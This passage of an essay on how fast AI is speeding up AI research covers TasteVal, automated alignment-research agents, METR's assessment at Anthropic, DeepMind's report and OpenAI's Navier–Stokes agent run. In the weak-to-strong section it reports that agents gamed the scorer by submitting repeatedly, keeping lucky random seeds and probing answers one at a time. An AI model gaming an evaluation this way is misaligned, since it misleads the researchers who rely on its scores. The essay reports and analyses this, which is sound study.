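A multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same chip, not the same time on half as many chips. Better taste therefore shortens the wait for experiments, which more copies or faster ones can't do. In the earlier example, experiments took three days of a ten-day research cycle, so more labor could make the cycle at most 3.3 times as fast. If copies with a multiplier of 2.3 ran the experiments, the experiments would take 1.3 days, and the limit would rise to 7.7 times.

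If the trend continued and applied to real research, a company with a three-month lead would have twice its rival's compute multiplier. With equal chips, its experiments would get as far in three months as the rival's would in six. Given the uncertainty in the trend, the leader's multiplier could be 1.5 to 3.4 times its rival's.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores, regardless of how soon each model reached them. Relative to the experts' scores, these doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration, so a three-month lead would improve the final result by about 15 percent. Newer models reach the expert's level much sooner, but they don't exceed it by a correspondingly large margin. The two measures use different scales, and doubling a score may be much harder than halving the time. Still, a leader wants to surpass experts, and the faster trend, in the time taken,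 largely measures how quickly models catch up with them.

The tasks are also easier to check than most research, because each has a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The 0.54 is a lower bound, because the experts had been able to see their scores. With so few tasks, the drop could also be due to chance. The best human runs began by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

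None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new invention. Most followed known recipes or combined published methods. The experts did not invent anything either, so the tasks may not have required invention. The models also cost much less than the experts (an average of $282 a run for Opus 5.5, compared with $9,123 for an expert) and might have done better with an equal budget.

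In one part of the study, Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether extra thinking can replace experiments, as Aschenbrenner had argued it could. They made Opus 5.0 keep thinking after each experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the next result had arrived. The model began to predict results in advance and to set conditions for stopping a test early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, while its total cost rose by 53 percent. The confidence interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

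When Jaffe and Sherburn added this trend to the AI Futures Model, the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate without limit rose from 51 to 88 percent. The trend also bears on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated that AI would have to make research about 15 percent more productive for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Better taste alone now makes experiment compute about 15 percent more productive per point. In a company with no human researchers, that would be enough for most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to researcher quality. If people still accounted for a third of research spending, it would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and it would not be enough anywhere in the range once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

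Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. The calculations assume that results from one chip with quick scoring also hold for a company's largest experiments, and that models improve equally fast at choosing which problems to work on, a skill TasteVal does not measure.

### Agents against researchers

Other experiments have let agents handle a whole project, from reading the literature to training a model, once people had chosen the problem and how to score it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of AI misbehavior, including deception and flattery, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and posted the results on a shared forum. Each attempt could use one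 chip for about half an hour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

Five agents working for 6.4 hours put in 32 agent-hours. The researchers had up to about 34 hours per problem, so an agent's hour was worth roughly as much as an expert's. None of the other experiments comes closer to supporting a one-to-one conversion, but the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how well it worked, while the agents could try again after every failure. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not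 treat the result as a direct comparison.

Earlier agents had beaten people who could test their own ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared agents with people on the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to label the examples. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

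The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they used repeated submissions to look for loopholes. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answers were correct. Even so, two of their methods also beat the human baseline on a separate set of math problems, and one of those beat it on coding problems too.

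Wen and colleagues tried another of the best methods in Anthropic's own training of Claude Sonnet 4, but it gained only half a point, no more than chance variation. They suspect they had not adapted the method well. Hundreds of agent-hours had solved the test problem without bringing measurable progress on the real one.

Chen and colleagues had more success with a large model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve a version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the version Anthropic released closed 72 percent. The test covered only the ten problems the agents were working on, so it does not show that the two versions were equally safe overall.

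Research is harder to automate when there is no score to measure progress. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals is better. Researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test used 92 comparisons in which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the higher-rated proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Almost all the models did about as well as random guessing.

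With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Baig and colleagues also measured agreement with experts, who agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals. A model could disagree with the experts and still be right about which proposals would have worked, but a company would have no quick way to find out.

TasteVal and TASTE measure different skills despite their similar names. In TasteVal, the model works on a problem already chosen for it and learns from successive results, whereas in TASTE it judges a whole project before work begins. If models are much better at the first than at the second, a leader could do a great deal of work on the problems its people chose, but it would depend on those people to choose well. Five people who each made one decision an hour would make about 2,250 decisions in three months.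 A company with 2.5 million raw labor-years would then do more than 1,000 labor-years of work for each decision.

### Adding more agents

Trammell proposed varying the number of agents on a problem, but none of the experiments described here did so. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine, Chen and colleagues used five agents in their main experiment, and METR and TasteVal tested one agent at a time.

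When Wen and colleagues let nine agents choose their own approaches, most soon settled on the same few ideas. When the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction, the group of agents improved faster and ended with a higher score. This is some evidence that copies of one model duplicate each other's work unless someone gives them different directions.

Chen and colleagues got a different result with a newer model. Their agents also converged, with 98 percent of the methods against flattery using the same basic approach. But giving five agents five different human ideas to start from did not help, and scores kept rising even as the range of ideas narrowed slightly. One possible explanation is that these problems had good solutions in the published literature, and all the agents had read the same survey of it. How much duplication hurts results may therefore depend on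 the problem as much as on the model.

Sharing results also seems to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in one run, the agents' score on reducing flattery fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent of the possible improvement. Each condition had only one run, so this result is only suggestive. Wen and colleagues found during development that agents did best when every finding was copied into their own workspace, where they could come across results they would not have known to search for.

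Trammell's test could distinguish between the competing assumptions fairly easily. Nine agents needed five days to reach 0.97 on the weak-to-strong problem. If ten times as many agents did ten times as much useful work, 90 agents would need 12 hours. With a parallelization exponent of 0.5, they would need about 38 hours. If adding agents beyond nine didn't help, they would still need five days.

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Each training run in their experiment took up to two hours. If every run took two hours, an eight-hour project would have time for four successive rounds, with agents learning from each round before starting the next, however many agents it used.

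## What has been observed inside AI companies

Controlled experiments leave out most of what happens between an idea and a finished model, including failed ideas, queues for chips and months of training. Measuring how much AI speeds up a whole company therefore requires studying the company itself. Developers rarely let outsiders do this, but Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026, and the result is the most direct evidence so far on today's progress multiplier.

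### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to a summary on an AI news site, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also reviewed Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

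Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

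Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this protected details that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to calculate a progress multiplier. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what had been removed, so readers have to rely on its judgment for much of what follows.

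The main evidence still open to inspection is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. METR included models that Anthropic never released and dated each model by the day most employees could use it. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, so one year at the new pace brought roughly as much progress as two years at the old one.

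| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own earlier estimate, with fewer internal models | about 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

The interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the wider range comes mostly from an assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. An index of this kind has no natural unit, so the size of a model's advance when it starts solving the hardest tasks depends on how much harder they are than the ones just below them. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

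The estimate also depends on the starting period. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterward look fast. The estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

The scores of released models alone could also mean that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with the model Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. A single jump would still be valuable, but it would be of little use for predicting progress in the coming months. The scores of the newer internal models continue along the steeper line, which makes a lasting change more likely.

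Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had seen redacted supporting evidence. Their conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI labor, such as hiring, buying chips, or finding a method that makes further progress easier. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers would have gained from that method even if AI had done none of their research.

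METR thinks such factors played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

In the interviews, one researcher recalled that programming a single idea could take up to two days, so some experiments were never run. With AI's help, staff now try far more ideas. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw early signs that it soon might. METR therefore observed mostly people working faster, rather than the workforce of independent copies assumed in counts of labor-years.

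In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine METR's two numbers to estimate that AI by itself now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They are forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Their figure follows if AI and everything else each multiply the pace, with a factor of 2^0.8 (1.74) for AI and 2^0.2 (1.15) for the rest, which together give a doubling. Dividing the extra progress in proportion instead would give AI a factor of 1.8, a small difference given the other uncertainties.

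A multiplier of 1.7 greatly surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a multiplier that high by November 2026 below 4 percent. The speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the slow corporations essay, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's staff had less reason to be surprised, since the company had published an estimate of 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's assessment.

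The whole group now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. The group changed its forecasts for several reasons, but calls METR's assessment the most important. The new forecasts therefore depend heavily on a guess of 80 percent, and the basis for that guess is mostly secret. If AI accounted for only half of the doubling, the multiplier would be 1.4.

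### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had already set a warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from more compute or other inputs.

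In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. Based on the published version, she thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold.

That reading is reasonable, but it isn't the only one possible. METR compared the present pace with the average over a year and a half, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained pace in the past, so a pace that is double METR's average may be less than double the policy's baseline. AI's own contribution, a factor of 1.7, is also less than a doubling. However, the policy also counts progress that Anthropic only expects. With the pace already near double and AI still improving, it would be hard for the company to argue for long that it expected less than a doubling.

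Anthropic's public risk report in August had been more cautious, describing the speed-up from AI as significant but still below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

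The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number, but it mattered because a rule used a sharp cutoff. The public learned of it three months later, a delay as long as the lead in the examples.

### A different answer from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind examined its own progress in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Decrypt covered in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

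A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and he gave no number for its effect. A factor can be major in the sense that nobody would want to work without it, yet barely change the pace of progress. Things may also have changed between the two statements, though a month is a short time for that.

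The measurements are too loose to show that Anthropic has pulled ahead of Google in automating its research. One of METR's alternative analyses puts Anthropic's speed-up at 1.1, which another company could fairly describe as no significant change. DeepMind also used a different index with a different history. If DeepMind's earlier progress was quick and Anthropic's was slow, the two companies could now be moving at the same speed even though DeepMind reports a ratio of 1 and Anthropic reports a ratio of 2.

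The 88 percent measures how independently AI works, not how fast the company moves, so it does not settle the question either. If the other 12 percent of changes took no human time and the rest took as long as before, engineers would finish their changes 1.14 times as fast. If AI also cut the time for the supervised changes to a fifth, engineers would work more than five times as fast, yet people would still be involved in 88 percent of the changes. METR describes people at Anthropic as directing the important work too.

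Differences in measurement are so far enough to explain the whole disagreement, but the companies may still differ because they have different models and may divide their chips differently between AI workers and experiments. Testing this would require scoring both companies' internal models on one index and dating each model by when staff began to use it. METR's estimate of 1.4, with all developers' models included, comes closest, but it lacks the other companies' unreleased models.

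### Why people speed up more than the company does

Anthropic's staff have reported gains far above any of these multipliers. In April 2026, they reported a gain of about four times. In October, they voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and on average said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the polls were exact, they would measure uplift, which has to pass through several stages before it becomes progress.

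Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding definition of a fourfold productivity gain. The company would be indifferent between its present situation and one without AI in which every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings, thinking and writing. The essay's author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful in the spring, and would have expected powerful AI much sooner if it had been.

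People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. The developers in METR's first trial thought they had worked faster with AI, but they had worked more slowly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer choices were coarse and the framing could affect the replies.

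Some of the gap remains even when people report their time correctly, because AI lets them do work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose an engineer used to take a week to program one experiment. With AI, the engineer can program the experiment and make three charts of old results in the same week, and each chart would have taken a week by hand. Measured by time saved, the uplift is 4. But if the engineer would have been willing to spend only half a day on each chart, the week's output is worth 1.3 weeks of work without AI. The experiments that Anthropic's researchers used to skip are worth more than such charts, though presumably less on average than the ones they had always run.

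Code counts have the same problem. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the true gain. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what the eightfold increase implies, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old and that coding takes half of a researcher's time. A standard economic formula then gives coding an exponent of 0.5, so eight times the code yields 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times the output. Output grows less than code in this formula because the researcher's other work has not grown to match. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

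Part of a researcher's job also doesn't get faster, such as reading ambiguous results, deciding what to try next and persuading colleagues to give up their chips. If coding used to take half the week, and AI makes it four times as fast but leaves the rest unchanged, the researcher completes the same kind of work 1.6 times as fast.

Researchers who work 1.6 times as fast cannot run 1.6 times as many experiments, because the company's supply of chips has not changed. If labor and experiment compute are equally important, software progress speeds up by the square root of 1.6, or about 1.26 times. If software accounts for half of AI progress and the other half comes from larger training runs, which keep growing at the usual rate, AI as a whole advances 1.13 times as fast.

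| Step | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Coding | 4 |
| A researcher's whole job, with half of it unchanged | 1.6 |
| Software progress, with experiment compute unchanged | 1.26 |
| All AI progress, with training compute on its old trend | 1.13 |

If the fourfold gain had been in the demanding sense, the second step would not have applied, software progress would have been twice as fast, and overall progress 1.5 times as fast. In one of their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI's contribution in May 2026 was 1.2. Reversing the same steps gives staff who were about twice as productive, not four times. This lower estimate fits the doubts about the April figure and the view of Cunningham and colleagues that the fourfold gain behind their 9 percent per index point was very likely too high.

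### Working back from the pace to the people

Cotra used the same chain in reverse for October. For overall progress to double while training compute stays on its old path, all the extra progress has to come from software. Software must now advance three times as fast if it had supplied half of progress, or two and a half times as fast if it had supplied two thirds. Cotra allows for some uncertainty about AI's share and uses a range of 2 to 3. Labor is only one of two equally important inputs to software research, so squaring that range gives a labor uplift between 4 and 9.

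Even that is only enough to start doubling the pace of progress. After months of faster progress, the company has used up the easy ideas sooner, and each new idea takes more work. Before AI, steady hiring and more chips made up for this. Hiring has not sped up to match the new pace, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at double the old rate. Cotra therefore estimates that the necessary uplift is now about tenfold. Cotra compares this to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people.

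The result of ten is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but this is weak confirmation because the result depends heavily on the assumption that labor and compute matter equally. If software must advance 2.5 times as fast, the company needs an uplift of 3.7 when labor has 70 percent of the weight and 21 when it has 30 percent. The polls would have looked roughly consistent with much of that range.

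Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a speed-up of about two from extra labor, with no sign yet of a compute bottleneck, rules out the strongest versions of the view that experiments limit progress. In the economic models, equal weights and a ρ of −1, for example, would cap the speed-up of software progress at two, however much labor a company added, but Cotra's calculation requires about 2.5. With a ρ of −0.4, the value Epoch AI's researchers took from manufacturing, a speed-up of 2.5 would require an uplift of about 11, which is compatible with the polls.

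At that ρ the ceiling is about 6, so compute could still stop the acceleration a little later. Davidson considers this the most plausible form of the bottleneck argument and has changed his view of it only slightly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis, so outsiders cannot check it.

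Davidson also points out that some of the recent progress happened because progress became easier, as with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The more of the acceleration we attribute to such luck, the less labor uplift we need to explain it, and the lower our estimate of AI's multiplier.

### Algorithms, chips and who gets the credit

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He also reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

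An outsider who thinks a model took 10^27 operations to train when it took 10^26 will attribute to chips a tenfold increase that never happened, and will underestimate the contribution of algorithms by the same factor. Kaplan's statement thus supports METR's conclusion that larger training runs did not cause the acceleration. It also changes Cotra's arithmetic. If software had supplied 90 percent of progress instead of half, software progress would need to be only 2.1 times as fast to double the overall rate. With equal weights, the labor uplift could then be as low as 4.5, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

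But the fact that most of the progress came from better algorithms doesn't show whether people or AI found them. People invented the methods behind earlier algorithmic progress, and a larger staff or a lucky discovery could account for some of the recent progress.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is consistent with his first point, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. But extra experiment compute would make AI's contribution harder to isolate. METR's confident statement concerns training compute. If Anthropic also had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend would have given it, its software progress would have been 1.4 times as fast without any help from AI, assuming equal weights on labor and compute. The labor uplift behind a 2.5-fold acceleration in software would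 then be about 3 instead of 6.

If compute carries more than half of the weight in research, labor has less effect on progress, so an observed speed-up implies a larger uplift. With software at 90 percent of progress but labor at only 30 percent of the weight in research, the uplift needed for a doubling is 12, the same as in the polls. One of Kaplan's two remarks therefore raises the estimate and the other lowers it. Anthropic's yearly totals for experiment compute and staff would settle the question, but the company has not published them.

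### What three months are worth at today's pace

At a multiplier of 1.7, a three-month lead yields about five months of progress. If METR is right about the doubling, total progress in those three months would equal six months at the historical pace. The total is higher because some of the doubling has causes other than AI.

| Overall pace | AI's share of the acceleration | Progress multiplier | Progress in a three-month lead |
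|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80 percent | 1.2 | 3.7 months |
| 2 | 50 percent | 1.4 | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 80 percent | 1.7 | 5.2 months |
| 3 | 80 percent | 2.4 | 7.2 months |

The multiplier could rise during the lead. If it went from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November and kept growing at that rate, it would reach 2.0 after another three months, and the lead would bring about five and a half months of progress. That is only slightly more than if the multiplier had stayed at 1.7, because it has little time to grow in one quarter. Two consecutive quarters of growth at the same rate would bring about 12 months of progress.

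The gap between a leader and a rival changes differently depending on whether they have the same multiplier, so it matters whether Anthropic and DeepMind really differ. If both companies progress 1.7 times as fast, the follower still arrives three months later. If only the leader has the 1.7 multiplier, its lead grows each quarter by about two months of progress at the old pace.

A few extra months of progress can take thousands of labor-years. A company with 2,000 researchers would do 500 labor-years of work in three months unaided. With Cotra's tenfold uplift, it would do the equivalent of 5,000, and the additional 4,500 would bring it about two extra months of progress.

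The 1.7 figure would not apply to a small group with private use of the best model, because it describes a whole company with its staff, experiment chips and training runs. On work that needs no experiments, such as legal analysis, the group would not face the limits that make an AI developer's progress smaller than its staff's uplift, so its members' own uplift would be the better guide. The size of their uplift on such tasks is unknown, because the October polls asked staff at an AI company about their own jobs.

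## Large agent runs on problems that computers can check

People who measure an AI lead in labor-years assume that groups of AIs can work independently. So far, AIs have done this mainly in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the result. Some of these groups have done work in days that would probably have taken experts years.

### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics in under four days. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. The agents proved that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it.

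OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run, which began on September 1 after the company heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI put a new, unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few others. The agents worked in groups and could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Two require a proof that flows always stay smooth, and two require a proof that they can break down. OpenAI gave the two kinds to separate groups, so it didn't have to guess which was true.

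Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and showed that these equations can break down with no outside force. This success led staff to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler result. Staff encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

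The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

Smithsonian Magazine wrote that the agents worked largely autonomously, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* said they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions fit OpenAI's account. The agents did the mathematics, but people decided which problem should get more agents and when the groups should share their findings. Those decisions may have taken little time but mattered a great deal, because each one redirected thousands of agents.

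### What an agent-hour was worth

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours. If each agent-hour was worth an hour of expert work, and an expert works 2,000 hours a year, the run did 440 raw labor-years. Seventeen mathematicians working on the problem full-time since 2000 would have put in about as much.

The 880,000 figure is probably too high, because agents joined during the run. If most of them arrived only after the Euler result, which took about 50 hours, they worked for at most 38 hours. The total would then be about 190 labor-years.

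The number of tokens gives a second estimate. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. Epoch AI estimates that human thought runs at 30,000 tokens an hour, which would make the total about 2,200 labor-years. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work on software tasks, and at that rate the total is between 65 and 650 labor-years. So 440 labor-years is a reasonable middle figure, but it could be five times too high or too low.

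None of these figures accounts for duplicated work. With the parallelization exponent of 0.5 from the earlier example, 10,000 agents count as 100, and the 440 labor-years fall to 4.4. The agents also had to coordinate, and they sent 2.7 million messages, or about one per agent every 20 minutes if all 10,000 worked the whole time.

OpenAI's next results suggest that an agent-hour can also be worth far more than an expert hour. In October, the company released a large set of proofs from an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put the number of results at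 372, so the total is about 1,100 hours, or just over half a labor-year.

One of the 372 was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, has worked toward a proof for as long as he has known her. An hour of ChatGPT Pro may use more than one copy of the model, and the average leaves out problems the model failed to solve. Even so, no plausible correction would make an agent-hour on these problems worth only an ordinary expert hour.

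The exchange rate therefore depends on the problem. Three hours may replace a career's work if the model can find the idea a proof needs, but if it can't, even a thousand labor-years may achieve nothing. For work like this, labor-years measure the effort that went into a run much better than they measure its value.

### Who found the method

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, were working privately toward the same prize. By August 15 they had used several AI models to prove that a smooth outside force can make solutions of the Euler equations break down, and they planned to attack Navier–Stokes the same way. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after hearing about their work, and that he knew of almost nobody else following this route. The pair had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster does not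 accuse OpenAI of using their work, but he says he got no answer when he asked whether it had trained its model on those sessions.

OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. In its September announcement, it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It also says the proofs differ significantly. The two Euler results are different theorems, because OpenAI's needs no outside force.

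The dispute affects how much of the work the 440 labor-years cover. They cover everything from the problem statement to the proof if the agents found the method themselves. If the agents had help, the figure covers only the last part, and the total should also include the years other people spent on the earlier work. The official problem already includes versions with an outside force, so the agents needed no leak to consider one. Choosing the right construction was much harder. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years on forced breakdowns, and the agents may have been able to read their published papers.

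Even a rumor with no mathematics in it was useful. It led OpenAI to spend heavily on these problems in the first week of September, and a report that someone has solved a problem is good evidence that a solution is within reach.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's work also gives a rough check on the value of an agent-hour. They had worked for about a year, so they spent at most two labor-years of their own time on their Euler result and several related ones. OpenAI's result took 100 agents a total of 5,000 agent-hours, or 2.5 labor-years. The ratio is close to one expert hour per agent-hour, but the two mathematicians relied heavily on AI and proved a different theorem.

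Another team's progress also suggests that OpenAI's lead was short. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for some 90 years, but by September 2026 that team was taking the same approach as OpenAI, so the run may have brought the proof forward by only weeks or months.

### Why cheap checking lets thousands work at once

A proof checker or a set of software tests can often show within seconds whether an agent's attempt worked, so experiment latency is close to zero. In 88 hours, one agent could run about 32,000 ten-second checks in a row. If every test were a two-hour training run, as in some of the AI research experiments, it could run 44.

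Easy checking also makes extra agents more useful. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent with 100 agents and 63 percent with 10,000. The checker rejects the wrong attempts. Without it, somebody would have to find the one good answer among thousands of bad ones. While the chance of success is small, doubling the number of agents nearly doubles it, so the parallelization exponent is close to 1. But copies of one model share weaknesses and tend to fail together, so the real gain is smaller.

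The Navier–Stokes run fits this description only partly, because Lean was used only after the agents had found the proof. During the search, they had to judge arguments in other ways. Anthropic gives more detail about such checks in a smaller run on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed each other's work. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they found a new lower bound. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by November, Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove a generalized version of the hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines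 of Lean code.

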